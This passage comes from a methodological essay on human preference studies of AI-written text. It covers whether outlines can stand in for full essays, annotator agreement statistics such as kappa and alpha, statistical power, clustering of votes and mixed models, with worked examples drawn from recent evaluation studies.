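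Poor execution does not seem to explain the drop, because reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which breaks the two studies down into their steps, attributes the gap to both the ideas and the judges. Reviewers of a proposal often have to speculate about results that reviewers of a finished project can see. Chance could also account for some of the drop, but probably not most of it. The 24 AI ideas had higher overall scores as proposals than the AI ideas in the first study as a whole, and unusually high scores tend to fall when new people judge the same thing.

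Essays are in one respect an easier case than research proposals, because a competent writer can usually turn a reasonable outline into some kind of essay, while a proposed experiment may not work. But an essay can fail when the writer looks for evidence and finds that the main claim is wrong. Outlines are likely to be least reliable for essays that depend on facts the writer has not yet checked.

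The previous section defined inspiration in terms of new ideas for the reader. An outline can convey these, so it should be a better stand-in for the essay when judging inspiration than when judging helpfulness, which includes accuracy. Even so, reviewers rated the AI's ideas more than a point lower for novelty and 1.76 points lower for excitement when they saw the finished work.

### The cost of an imperfect match

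An outline that only roughly predicts preferences between essays makes a real difference harder to detect. Let *p* be the share of votes that A would win with full essays, and let *c* be the probability that an annotator's outline vote matches their essay vote. A then wins an outline vote in two ways. The annotator prefers A's essay and the votes match, or prefers B's essay and the votes do not match:

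A's share of outline votes = *pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)

If A's margin on essays is *m*, then *p* = ½ + *m*. Substituting this gives

A's share of outline votes = ½ + (2*c* − 1)*m*

The margin is therefore multiplied by 2*c* − 1. The number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so the study needs 1/(2*c* − 1)² times as many votes. The table starts from an essay margin of 0.10.

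| Match between outline and essay votes | Margin on outlines | Votes needed, relative to essays |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.100 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.080 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 0.060 | 2.8 |
| 69.4% | 0.039 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 25 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

With the 69.4% from *SurveyLens*, a 60% win rate on essays would become 53.9% on outlines. Matching the information in 90 essay votes would take about 600 outline votes. At three minutes each, those take 30 hours, compared with just under 19 hours for the essays at 12.5 minutes each. Outlines would then cost more time than they save. They save time only if

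*c* > ½ + ½ × √(time per outline pair / time per essay pair)

With these times, the votes have to match at least 74.5% of the time.

The formula assumes that mismatches favour neither system. This assumption is the most likely to fail, and collecting more votes cannot correct the resulting bias. Suppose A writes neater headings, so annotators who prefer A's essay choose A's outline 80% of the time, but those who prefer B's essay choose B's outline only 60% of the time. If the essays are equally good, each system would get 45 of 90 essay votes. On outlines, A would get 36 votes from the first group and 18 from the second, for a total of 54 of 90, the same result as in the running example.

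The formula also assumes that *c* is the same for every pair. Mismatches are probably more common when two essays are close, so a lead that comes from clear wins would shrink less than the table suggests. Using the formula in reverse to turn 60% on outlines into 76% on essays would be unreliable, since a small error in *c* would change the answer greatly.

Annotators' choices would not always match even if they read the same essays twice. The painting experts in Zhao and colleagues' study, for example, sometimes changed their answers when they saw a pair again. An 85% match between annotators' choices on outlines and on essays could therefore be about as good as their consistency allows.

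### Checking some of the full essays

Researchers who use outlines can check on a random sample whether full essays produce the same preferences. In the running example, they could choose ten of the 30 pairs before anyone votes and have both systems write the full essays. A few weeks after judging the outlines, the same annotators compare these essays with the sides reshuffled. This takes the panel another 5 to 7.5 hours. New annotators would not remember the outlines, but any difference in votes could then come from the change of people as well as the change of text.

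The researchers then compare each annotator's two votes on the same pair. The result might look like this:

| | Essay vote for A | Essay vote for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline vote for A | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Outline vote for B | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 15 | 15 | 30 |

The outline and essay votes match in 21 of 30 cases, or 70%. A wins 60% of the outline votes but only 50% of the essay votes, because six of the nine mismatches favour A on the outline and three favour it on the essay. This is a warning sign but weak evidence, since nine mismatches would split at least this unevenly about half the time if both directions were equally likely.

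The match rate is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 83% even if all 30 comparisons were independent. At 83%, an outline study needs a little over twice as many votes as an essay study, and at 52% it is practically useless. A check on ten pairs can reveal that outlines are a very bad substitute for essays, but it cannot show that they are a good one. If the essay votes disagree with the outline votes, the researchers should read more essays or limit their claim to outlines.

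### Reading part of the essay

An excerpt shows the prose, evidence and reasoning within a paragraph, which an outline leaves out. But it doesn't show the overall structure, so annotators cannot tell whether the essay answers an objection elsewhere or repeats itself later. Two 300-word excerpts take as long to read as the two outlines.

The choice of excerpt can favour one system. Showing only the openings favours the system that writes stronger introductions, and Lv and colleagues warn that annotators tend to make up their minds after the first few paragraphs. Xi and colleagues shortened articles for their model judge by repeatedly removing the shortest section until fewer than 2,000 words remained, which could easily delete a concise conclusion. It is fairer to pick a random position for each prompt and take the excerpt from that point in both essays.

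Judging one complete section is another option, but a section can exaggerate a system's overall advantage. In *PaperOrchestra*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a system of the same name that turns research notes and experimental results into a full paper. Eleven AI researchers made 180 comparisons, judging both the literature review and the paper as a whole. Against two other AI systems, PaperOrchestra's win rate was 50 to 68 percentage points higher than its opponent's on the literature review, but only 14 to 38 points higher on the whole paper. The system has a component dedicated to finding and checking references, so it should do best on the literature review. A study of that section alone would have identified the right winner but overstated its lead on the whole paper.

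Annotators can also judge a long text in small pieces instead of giving the whole text one score. *LongEval* (Krishna and colleagues, 2023) recommends this for checking whether long summaries are faithful to their sources. This method suits questions of accuracy, because a reader can check most claims one at a time. It is less suitable for choosing the better essay, since a paragraph that is excellent by itself may add nothing to the argument.

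For the running example, a reasonable compromise would be to show each outline with a random 200-word excerpt from its essay, so annotators see both the structure and a sample of the writing. Each pair would take under five minutes, and the whole panel would need about seven hours, less than half the time needed for full essays.

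## How much do annotators agree, and what does agreement show?

A united panel and a divided one can produce the same win rate, so papers usually report agreement too. Several different measures are called agreement, and the same votes can score high on one and low on another.

### Raw agreement

Raw agreement is the share of judgements that match. The strictest version counts only unanimous choices. In the running example, all three annotators chose the same outline in 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%.

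Pairwise agreement compares the annotators two at a time. Three annotators give three such comparisons for every pair of outlines. All three match when the vote is unanimous, but only one matches when it splits 2–1. The 12 unanimous pairs therefore contribute 36 matches and the 18 split pairs contribute 18, which makes 54 out of 90, or 60%. (System A's win rate is also 54 out of 90, but that is a coincidence.)

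Some papers instead report the share of votes that match the majority. In the running example, 36 votes on the unanimous pairs and 36 on the split pairs match, so the share is 72 of 90, or 80%. This share is high for any panel of three choosing between two options. It can't fall below 67%, because at least two of the three votes always match the majority, and annotators who tossed coins would average 75%.

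### Correcting for chance

Two people who guess between two options will agree about half the time. Chance-corrected statistics subtract the agreement that guessing would produce and divide by the most that anyone could achieve beyond it:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance. The main statistics differ in how they estimate chance agreement and in the kinds of data they can handle.

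Cohen's kappa is for two annotators who judge the same items. It estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator chooses each option. Suppose that in the running example the first annotator chose A in 20 of the 30 pairs, the second chose A in 16, and they agreed on 18. By chance, both would choose A in 20/30 × 16/30 = 35.6% of pairs and both would choose B in 10/30 × 14/30 = 15.6%, so chance agreement is 51.1%. Kappa is then (0.600 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.18. For a larger panel, researchers can calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators and average the results.

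Fleiss' kappa handles any number of annotators in one calculation. Different people may judge different pairs, as long as every pair gets the same number of votes. Observed agreement is the pairwise figure, and chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares of all votes that went to each option. In the running example, A has 60% of the votes and B has 40%:

chance agreement = 0.60² + 0.40² = 0.52

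Fleiss' kappa = (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.17

Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of the three because it allows missing votes and, on a graded scale, can treat "better" against "much better" as a smaller disagreement than "better" against "worse". It also corrects slightly for sample size. In the running example, the chance that two of the 90 votes drawn at random differ is 2 × 54 × 36 / (90 × 89) = 0.485. With an observed disagreement of 0.40, alpha is 1 − 0.40 / 0.485 = 0.18, almost the same as Fleiss' kappa.

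Unanimity should also be compared with chance. If three annotators vote at random, the probability that they all choose the same option is the sum of the cubes of each option's share of the votes. With two equally popular options, this is 2 × 0.5³ = 25%. With three, such as A, B and tie, it is 3 × (1/3)³ = 11%. In the running example, the shares are 60% and 40%, so random voting would give 0.216 + 0.064 = 28%, or about eight unanimous pairs, compared with the 12 observed.

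In Wang and colleagues' study of research proposals, which allowed ties, annotators were unanimous on no more than 12% of the comparisons with human-derived proposals. That is about what guessing would produce. With three options, chance agreement is 11% if annotators use them equally and higher if they don't. It would be 14%, for example, if 20% of votes were ties and the rest split evenly. Annotators were unanimous on 27% to 32% of the comparisons with the untrained model. Few of those pairs ended in a tie, so chance agreement was probably higher there. If 10% of votes were ties, it would be 18%. Agreement on these comparisons was therefore better than chance, but by less than the 11% figure suggests.

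### High raw agreement with a low kappa

When nearly all the votes go to one option, annotators can agree most of the time and still have a kappa near zero. In *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives* (Pham, Russell and colleagues, 2025), language models assembled stories mostly from passages copied out of human-written books. Three hired annotators read 30 of these "Frankentexts" and answered yes-or-no questions about each, including whether it was relevant to the writing prompt. On relevance, 92.2% of the votes matched the majority, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.040. The annotators judged single stories rather than pairs, though kappa is calculated the same way for side-by-side votes.

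The published figures are consistent with 82 of the 90 answers being "yes", with two of the eight "no" answers on the same story and the other six on six different stories. Pairwise agreement would then be 84.4%. But two people who said "yes" 91% of the time without reading the stories would agree on 83.8% of them, so this agreement would be barely higher than chance.

Both figures are correct because the annotators agreed that the stories were generally relevant, but not on which few were irrelevant. With so few irrelevant stories, the sample has little variation for kappa to measure, so a low value is no reason to think the annotators were careless. A high raw figure can also be misleading. When the same annotators judged whether a person or an AI had written each story, 74.4% of votes matched the majority, about what coin tosses would give, and kappa was −0.075.

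A preference study has the same problem when one system is much better. Suppose A wins 81 of the 90 votes in the running example, and B's nine votes fall on nine different pairs. Pairwise agreement is 80%, but chance agreement is 0.90² + 0.10² = 82%, so Fleiss' kappa is −0.11. The negative value means that the annotators agreed less often than expected by chance, even though they strongly preferred A.

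Kappa depends on whether researchers record votes by system ("A" or "B") or by side ("left" or "right"). If A is on the left in half the pairs, the same votes will split about evenly between the sides, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. Kappa by side measures whether annotators pick the same text in each pair, and it counts a shared general preference for A as agreement. Kappa by system measures whether they agree on which pairs are exceptions to that preference. For most preference studies, kappa by side is closer to what readers want to know, but researchers should report which they used. The choice matters less in the original running example, where kappa is 0.17 by system and 0.20 by side.

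### Agreement in recent studies

Agreement varies widely among recent studies. In the table below, the highest agreement on a forced choice comes from Lv and colleagues, whose experts compared research reports. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) asked participants recruited online to choose between AI-written arguments for banning single-use plastics. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), students compared AI-written short stories on five qualities, such as empathy and narrative complexity, then chose the one they preferred overall.

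In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied AI texts meant to imitate a particular author. Annotators compared two texts on coverage of the requested content, similarity to the author's style, and "copy-editing", meaning which text they would use to develop their own reply. In Pham and colleagues' side-by-side study, annotators read two stories for the same prompt and scored them on five scales.

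| Study and task | Panel | Format | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, 5,651 pairs of research reports | 3 of 16 experts per pair | Forced choice | 71.4% | Fleiss' kappa 0.428 |
| Bamberger and colleagues, 50 pairs of arguments | 288 online participants, 10 pairs each | Forced choice | 56.0% | Alpha 0.118 |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, 60 pairs of stories | 7 undergraduates | Forced choice | 53.9% | Alpha 0.070 |
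| Pham and colleagues, 20 pairs of stories | 3 hired annotators | Scores from 1 to 7 | Not applicable | Alpha 0.52 to 0.81 |
| Jangra and colleagues, 396 pairs, content | 3 online annotators | 4 options | 77.9% | None given |
| The same pairs, style | The same annotators | 5 options | 64.1% | None given |
| The same pairs, copy-editing | The same annotators | 5 options | 40.0% | None given |

These studies' agreement figures are not a sound basis for ranking them. The 77.9% for content is the highest raw agreement in the table, but it is not corrected for chance. Jangra and colleagues put chance agreement at 20% because there were five options, which would be right only if annotators used all five equally. They mostly gave undecided answers, most often that both texts were equally good. The three annotators chose a clear winner for only 91, 35 and 43 of the 396 pairs. If 80% of answers were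 the same undecided option, chance agreement would be at least 64%, about the agreement the study reports for style.

The options also differed between criteria. Content had two undecided options, while copy-editing had three: using a mixture of both texts, using either, or using neither. Two annotators with no strong preference could easily choose different ones. Jangra and colleagues conclude that preferences about style are more subjective than preferences about content. This is plausible, and the order of the three criteria was the same when the annotators repeated the task on 129 pairs a month later, but the raw figures are weak support for the conclusion.

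Agreement also depends on how different the outputs are. The short stories came from closely matched models, so annotators often had little difference to judge. An earlier study with the same quality scales used stories by people and by much weaker models. Its average rating had a reliability of 0.60, compared with about 0.27 for an average of five readers in the newer study. The scales may work as well as before, but the differences between stories are now smaller. Lv and colleagues deliberately made their task harder by keeping only the best two reports for each question, so their 0.428 is a better result than the same figure would be on an easier task.

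Agreement varies widely by criterion, even with the same annotators and outputs. For the short stories, alpha was 0.186 for empathy but only 0.018 for narrative complexity. Agreement also varies by subject. In the study by Lv and colleagues, Fleiss' kappa was 0.503 for reports on law and regulation and 0.348 for those on the arts.

How votes are recorded can matter more than any of this. The story study's figures imply that chance agreement was 50%, which is what recording votes by side would produce. The study's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, won about 65% of the votes for provoking emotion. Recording those votes by system instead would raise chance agreement on that criterion to 54.5% and lower kappa from 0.08 to about −0.01.

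### Labels such as "moderate"

Lv and colleagues describe their kappa as "moderate agreement". The label comes from a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary", but many papers use them as if they were a pass mark.

The labels don't adjust for the factors that raise or lower kappa. In the example where A won 81 of 90 votes, agreement would be "poor" if researchers recorded votes by system and "moderate" if they recorded them by side. The labels also don't show how uncertain the estimate is. Lv and colleagues had thousands of pairs, so the 95% confidence interval for their kappa was narrow, from 0.412 to 0.444. The running example has only 30 pairs, and its interval extends from about −0.08 to 0.41, or from below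 chance to the edge of "moderate".

How much agreement is enough depends on what the votes are for. A kappa of 0.4 may be adequate for finding which system people prefer on average, but too low for training data, where each label matters.

### Why annotators disagree

Annotators may disagree because someone was careless, the criterion was vague, the outputs were about equally good, or different annotators want different things from a text. These causes call for different responses. For example, adding annotators will average out careless mistakes but will not fix a criterion that people understand in different ways.

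| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Include pairs in which one output is obviously damaged | The annotator sometimes prefers the damaged output |
| Vague criterion | Ask for written reasons, then clarify the question and test it on new pairs | The reasons concern different qualities, and agreement rises after the change |
| Near-equal outputs | Allow ties or a "close call" box, and repeat some pairs | Annotators contradict themselves, mainly on pairs they call close |
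| Different tastes | Repeat some pairs and compare each annotator's pattern of votes | Annotators are consistent with themselves but differ from one another |

Having annotators judge the same pairs twice helps separate lasting differences between people from passing ones. Suppose each annotator in the running example judges ten pairs again with the sides swapped, and 27 of the 30 repeated votes (90%) match the originals. If the annotators all had the same preferences and occasionally slipped, they would agree with one another about as often as with themselves. They agree with one another only 60% of the time, so most of the disagreement must come from lasting differences, either in taste or in how they understand the question. If only 18 of the 30 repeated votes (60%) matched, there would be no sign of lasting differences, and the likely causes of disagreement would be carelessness or outlines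 that are hard to tell apart. The researchers should leave a few weeks between the two rounds, because annotators who remember their first answers will seem more consistent than they are.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* makes the most detailed attempt to rule out carelessness. The annotators' median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds, and they kept a steady pace. For six of the seven, the choice on at least one quality matched their overall preference well, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.47 and 0.83. The qualities that best predicted the overall choice differed from person to person. Some annotators relied mainly on how engaging and authentic a story was, while others weighed many qualities. The paper concludes that the disagreement reflects real differences between readers.

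Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. An annotator who picked a story on a whim and then, through the halo effect, favoured it on every quality would also look consistent. The paper notes that all seven annotators agreed on three pairs where the difference in quality was clear, but coin tosses would produce about one unanimous vote in a set of 60 pairs. The individual win rates are more convincing. One annotator preferred the reasoning model in 80% of pairs and another in only 37%. If everyone had the same taste, few annotators would be more than 13 percentage points from the panel's average of 55%. Differences this large suggest that at least some annotators had lasting preferences of their own, but don't show what those preferences were.

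The causes can occur together, so finding one does not rule out the others. For example, an annotator is most likely to fall back on personal taste when two outputs are equally good and the question is vague.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

Researchers usually reduce the votes on each pair to one label by majority, which treats the outvoted annotator as mistaken. Michael Zhang and colleagues argued against this in *Diverging Preferences* (2024). They sorted the causes of disagreement in human preference datasets into four groups: prompts that leave the task unclear, differences in response style, refusals to answer, and annotation errors. Only annotation errors are noise in the ordinary sense. If one person wants a short answer and another a detailed one, a model trained on the majority label learns that the shorter answer is better or worse, and its training data doesn't show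 that people differ.

For the short stories, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* takes a similar view. When agreement is close to chance, it calls the majority vote "a fragile artifact of the specific annotator sample" and recommends describing the range of preferences. This warning is reasonable for the running example, where 18 of the 30 majorities would have changed if one annotator on the winning side had voted differently.

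There is still a good case for a single label. Some questions have a right answer, and if two annotators disagree about whether an outline gives the correct date, one of them is wrong. Sometimes one option has to be chosen for everyone, as when a school buys a single writing tool. And with a small panel, the votes on one pair are weak evidence of the range of opinion. If two of three annotators prefer A, a 95% confidence interval for the share of similar people who would prefer A runs from about 9% to 99%.

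Small studies can learn more from each person's votes across all the pairs than from the split on any one pair. Three votes on a pair are too few to show whether an outline divides readers, but 30 votes from one person can show that this person usually prefers the longer outline. Researchers who need a single label for each pair can use the majority vote and still publish every annotator's votes, which takes almost no extra work.

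### Reliable averages from unreliable votes

A single vote can be unreliable even when the average of many votes is not. The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown worked out the relationship in 1910. If *r* is the reliability of one annotator's votes, the reliability of the average of *k* annotators is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Reliability is the correlation to expect between this panel's average votes on each pair and those of another panel of the same size, drawn from the same kind of people. Kappa or alpha can serve as an estimate of *r*. For the short stories, *r* is 0.07, so the average of the seven annotators has a reliability of

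7 × 0.07 / (1 + 6 × 0.07) = 0.49 / 1.42 = 0.35

That is five times the reliability of a single vote, but still low. The table applies the formula to other values from this section. A reliability of 0.80 is a common target for averages, though it is as arbitrary as the labels for kappa.

| Source of the value | One annotator | Three annotators | Seven annotators | Annotators needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
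| Short stories | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 54 |
| Arguments about plastics | 0.118 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 30 |
| Running example | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 20 |
| Research reports | 0.428 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 6 |

Bamberger and colleagues collected far more votes per pair than a small panel could provide. Their 288 participants cast 2,880 votes on 50 pairs, or almost 58 per pair. Individual participants barely agreed more than they would by chance (alpha = 0.118), but the formula gives their averages a reliability of about 0.89. Another crowd of the same kind would probably favour much the same arguments, so the data are useful despite the low alpha.

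A model can match the majority vote of a panel more often than two experts agree with each other, because a majority is more stable than one expert's vote. Lv and colleagues treat their 71.4% pairwise agreement as a practical upper limit for a model that predicts the majority of three experts' votes, but the true limit is higher. Suppose that in every pair, 83% of experts would prefer the same report. Two experts would then agree 72% of the time and three would be unanimous 58% of the time, close to the figures in the study. A model that always chose the more popular report would match the majority 92% of the time. Real pairs differ in difficulty, so 92% is only an illustration.

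The formula assumes that annotators err independently and that extra annotators resemble those already on the panel. Averaging the judgments of twenty graduate students from one department might give a very reliable measure of that department's preferences, which other people may not share.

Reliability also describes how well the votes distinguish one pair from another, which is different from how well they establish the overall winner. Suppose that in each of the 30 pairs, 60% of all readers would choose A. Two annotators would agree 52% of the time, which is the chance level when votes are recorded by system, so kappa would be zero. Adding annotators would not reveal a pair on which A did better than on the others, because A does equally well on all of them. A study with enough votes could still detect A's overall lead.

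### Agreeing on the wrong answer

If all three people in the running example always chose the longer outline, kappa for votes recorded by side would be 1, but a program that only counts words could have produced the same votes.

Annotators also share mistakes in practice. In Chi and colleagues' study of emotional support, the majority of lay annotators often missed cases where an AI sided with the user. Adding more lay annotators might not have helped, because people who lack the same training tend to overlook the same things.

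To check for this kind of error, researchers need a standard from outside the panel, such as a false date they have put in one of the outlines. If all three annotators miss the date and choose that outline for its clear structure, agreement goes up.

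## How large a difference can a small study detect?

In the running example, System A won the majority vote on 18 of the 30 pairs. Two equally good systems would often split 30 pairs at least that unevenly, just as a fair coin flipped 30 times often lands on the same side 18 or more times. The researchers need to know whether luck could account for A's lead before they try to explain why annotators preferred it.

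### Significance and confidence intervals

The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction, if the two systems were equal. For 18 wins in 30 it is 0.36, which does not mean that the systems have a 36% chance of being equal. By convention, a result is statistically significant if p is below 0.05. Twenty wins would give 0.099 and 21 would give 0.043, so A needed 21 wins, or 70%, to reach significance.

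A confidence interval is more informative because it shows which true win rates fit the data. For an observed rate *p* from *n* independent results, the Wilson method, which works well in small samples, gives a 95% interval of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

If annotators prefer model A's output to model B's in 18 of 30 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for A's win rate runs from 42% to 75%. The result is therefore compatible with A being somewhat worse than B and with A winning three times out of four.

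Applying the same formula to the 54 wins in 90 votes gives a range of about 50% to 70%, with a p-value of 0.07. One more vote for A would have made the result significant. This analysis looks much better for A, but it treats the 90 votes as 90 separate opinions.

### Power

Power is the probability that a study will produce a significant result when a real difference exists. Suppose A's true win rate is 60% and it needs to win at least 21 of 30 independent pairs for the result to be significant. The chance of that is only 18%, so the study would probably miss the difference.

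Lee gives a formula for the number of votes needed. For the usual 5% significance level and 90% power, it is

*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4 × margin²) ≈ 2.63 / margin²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 1.28 gives 90% power. Many researchers accept 80% power, which changes 1.28 to 0.84 and 2.63 to 1.96.

| True win rate | Margin | Votes for 90% power | Votes for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
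| 55% | 0.05 | about 1,050 | about 785 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 | 196 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 117 | 87 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 | 49 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 29 | 22 |

A study with 90 votes can reliably detect a win rate of about 67%, and one with 30 votes can reliably detect a win rate of about 80%. These are best cases, because Lee assumes every vote is independent and leaves out ties.

Lee also checked how large margins are in practice, using two datasets introduced in 2023. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a website enter their own prompts and compare two anonymous models' answers. In MT-Bench, people compare answers to a fixed set of questions. The Arena figures cover matchups with at least 200 votes.

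| | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Matchups between models | 34 | 15 |
| Median margin | 0.321 | 0.285 |
| Votes needed at that margin | 26 | 32 |
| Matchups with a margin of 0.10 or less | 6 (17.6%) | 3 (20.0%) |
| Median margin among those | 0.072 | 0.037 |
| Votes needed at that margin | 506 | 1,878 |

Most of these matchups were easy enough that a panel of three could have settled them. The difficult ones were between models of similar quality, as is usual when researchers compare a new version of a system with the previous one. Close matchups also made up 14.2% of a dataset of image preferences and 41% of a dataset of code preferences.

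Lee concludes that curated question sets such as MT-Bench produce larger margins and so need fewer votes. The table does not support this, since MT-Bench has a smaller median margin than the Arena and slightly more close matchups. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that win rates vary more from prompt to prompt in the Arena, where the variation was about 1.5 times as large among matchups that appear in both datasets.

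A small sample can look sufficient when people strongly prefer one system. Shaib and colleagues resampled their votes on 100 news articles and concluded that 50 articles were enough to tell which summariser people preferred. That is reasonable for GPT-4, which won 79% of votes against one rival and needed only about 31 votes by Lee's rule. It is not safe for StableLM, which won 54% against FlanT5. If 54% were the true rate, about a quarter of studies with 50 independent votes would put the wrong system ahead. Resampling also cannot show whether the votes on the original 100 articles favoured the right system.

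### Small studies exaggerate the differences they find

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined 41 papers from a 2019 conference in which people scored the output of language systems. In 69% of the experiments, people scored 100 items or fewer, and 57% collected three scores per item. Simulations based on larger datasets suggested that three annotators and 100 items would usually be too few to detect a difference between systems of less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median panel size in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* is three, so the typical panel has not grown since.

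Card and colleagues also explain why readers should be suspicious of a significant result from a small study. If 65% of people prefer system B, a study of 100 people has a better than 80% chance of finding a significant difference, while a study of 25 has about a 30% chance. In the smaller study, B's lead is significant only if at least 18 people, or 72%, choose B, so every significant lead for B is larger than the true one.

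The running example has the same problem. If A's true win rate is 60%, only studies in which A wins 70% or more will reach significance, so every significant study will report at least twice the true margin. If journals publish only those studies, readers will think A is far better than it is.

### No significant difference does not mean no difference

A result like 18 wins in 30 does not support a paper's claim that the two systems "performed comparably", because the interval still includes a win rate of 75%. Even an exact draw can be uninformative. In Wang and colleagues' study of research proposals, the trained model and the human-derived proposals each won 25 overall comparisons and tied in ten. The interval around that 50% runs from 38% to 62%, so either could have an advantage large enough to matter.

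Lee recommends calling such a study underpowered. To claim that two systems are equal in practice, researchers should decide which differences are too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval falls within that range. If they treat any win rate between 45% and 55% as equal in practice, they need about 380 independent votes, even if the votes split exactly in half. Showing that two systems are nearly equal usually takes more data than showing that one is clearly better.

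### Why 90 votes are not 90 independent facts

If three annotators judge the same pair of outlines and model A's happens to be excellent on that prompt, all three will probably choose it, so the second and third votes add little to the first. Statisticians call this clustering. Votes also cluster by annotator, because someone who likes A's style will tend to choose A on every prompt.

The *design effect* measures how much information clustering removes. When every annotator judges the same number of pairs and every pair gets the same number of votes, it is

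design effect = 1 + (votes per pair − 1) × *r*ₚ + (votes per annotator − 1) × *r*ₐ

Here *r*ₚ is the correlation between two people's votes on the same pair, and *r*ₐ is the correlation between one person's votes on different pairs. Dividing the number of votes by the design effect gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative.

In the running example, *r*ₚ is 1/6, or about 0.17, the same as kappa for votes recorded by system. If annotators had no lasting leanings towards A or B, *r*ₐ would be zero and the design effect would be 1 + 2 × 1/6 = 1.33. The 90 votes would be equivalent to about 68 independent votes, and the interval would widen to 48% to 71%. If the panel had been unanimous on every pair, *r*ₚ would be 1 and the 90 votes would be equivalent to only 30. High agreement makes each majority more trustworthy, but extra votes on the same pair then add less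 information about the systems.

Clustering by annotator can increase the design effect more, because each person casts so many votes. With *r*ₐ at just 0.05, it adds 29 × 0.05 = 1.45, for a total of 2.78. The 90 votes are then equivalent to about 32 independent votes, and the interval is nearly as wide as the one for the 30 majorities.

The table of splits in the running example doesn't show whether this has happened. It fits a panel whose members chose A 20, 18 and 16 times, which is about as much variation as chance would produce, but it also fits one whose members chose A 27, 15 and 12 times. In the second panel, A's lead comes entirely from one annotator, without whom A would have won only 27 of 60 votes, or 45%. Reporting each annotator's win rate takes just one extra line in a paper, and with a small panel it is more useful than a p-value.

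### Mixed models

A mixed model estimates a system's overall win rate while allowing for both kinds of clustering. For votes, a common version is

log-odds that annotator *a* chooses A on pair *i* = *b* + *u*ᵢ + *v*ₐ

The log-odds are the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). The constant *b* is the general preference for A, *u*ᵢ is an adjustment for the pair, and *v*ₐ is an adjustment for the annotator. The model assumes that each set of adjustments comes from a bell curve and estimates the width of each curve. Statisticians call *u* and *v* random effects because the model treats the pairs and annotators in the study as samples from larger populations.

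The result of a small study can depend on whether researchers treat the rated items or the annotators as the sample. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) reanalysed their own study, in which three Bangla speakers scored how well emojis from eight language models captured the emotion in 290 sentences. Each annotator scored every output from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 scores in total. The usual test averages the three scores for each output and treats the sentences as the sample. By that test, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the annotators as the sample instead, none did. The annotators' disagreement about which models were better was larger than the differences between the models' average scores.

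A test with three annotators as its sample has very little power and would detect only large, consistent differences, so this result does not prove that the eight models were equally good. The reanalysis shows that the 19 significant results describe these three people and may not apply to other Bangla speakers.

A mixed model cannot justify conclusions about annotators beyond a panel of three, because three people are too few to estimate how much annotators vary. The model may estimate zero variation between annotators because these three happened to be similar. With so few people, it is more honest to report each annotator's results and limit the claim to the panel.

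### Seven readers and 60 pairs of stories

The short-story study *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* shows how much a fuller analysis can change a result. Its researchers chose the seven undergraduates from 70 applicants in English and psychology. Each undergraduate answered six questions about each of the 60 pairs, which gave 2,520 votes.

The pairs came from three matchups, each using the same 20 story premises. Two compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, one with GPT-5 adjusting its own reasoning length and the other with its reasoning effort set to high. The third compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. The table gives the reasoning model's share of the 140 overall preference votes in each matchup. The third column gives Wilson intervals calculated as if the votes were independent, and the last gives the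 paper's intervals from a mixed model with pairs and annotators as random effects.

| Matchup | Win rate | Interval if votes were independent | Interval from the mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic) against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 52% to 68% | 43% to 78% |
| GPT-5 (high) against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 55% to 70% | 46% to 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 35% to 51% | 27% to 58% |

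If the votes are treated as independent, readers' preference for GPT-5 is statistically significant in both of its matchups, but neither preference is significant under the mixed model.

Most of the change comes from differences between the annotators, who individually chose the reasoning models between 36.7% and 80% of the time. For the first matchup, the estimated standard deviation on the log-odds scale was 0.7 between annotators and zero between pairs. If a typical annotator chooses GPT-5 60% of the time, annotators one standard deviation above and below would choose it about 75% and 43% of the time. Because preferences vary this much, another seven students could easily favour GPT-4o.

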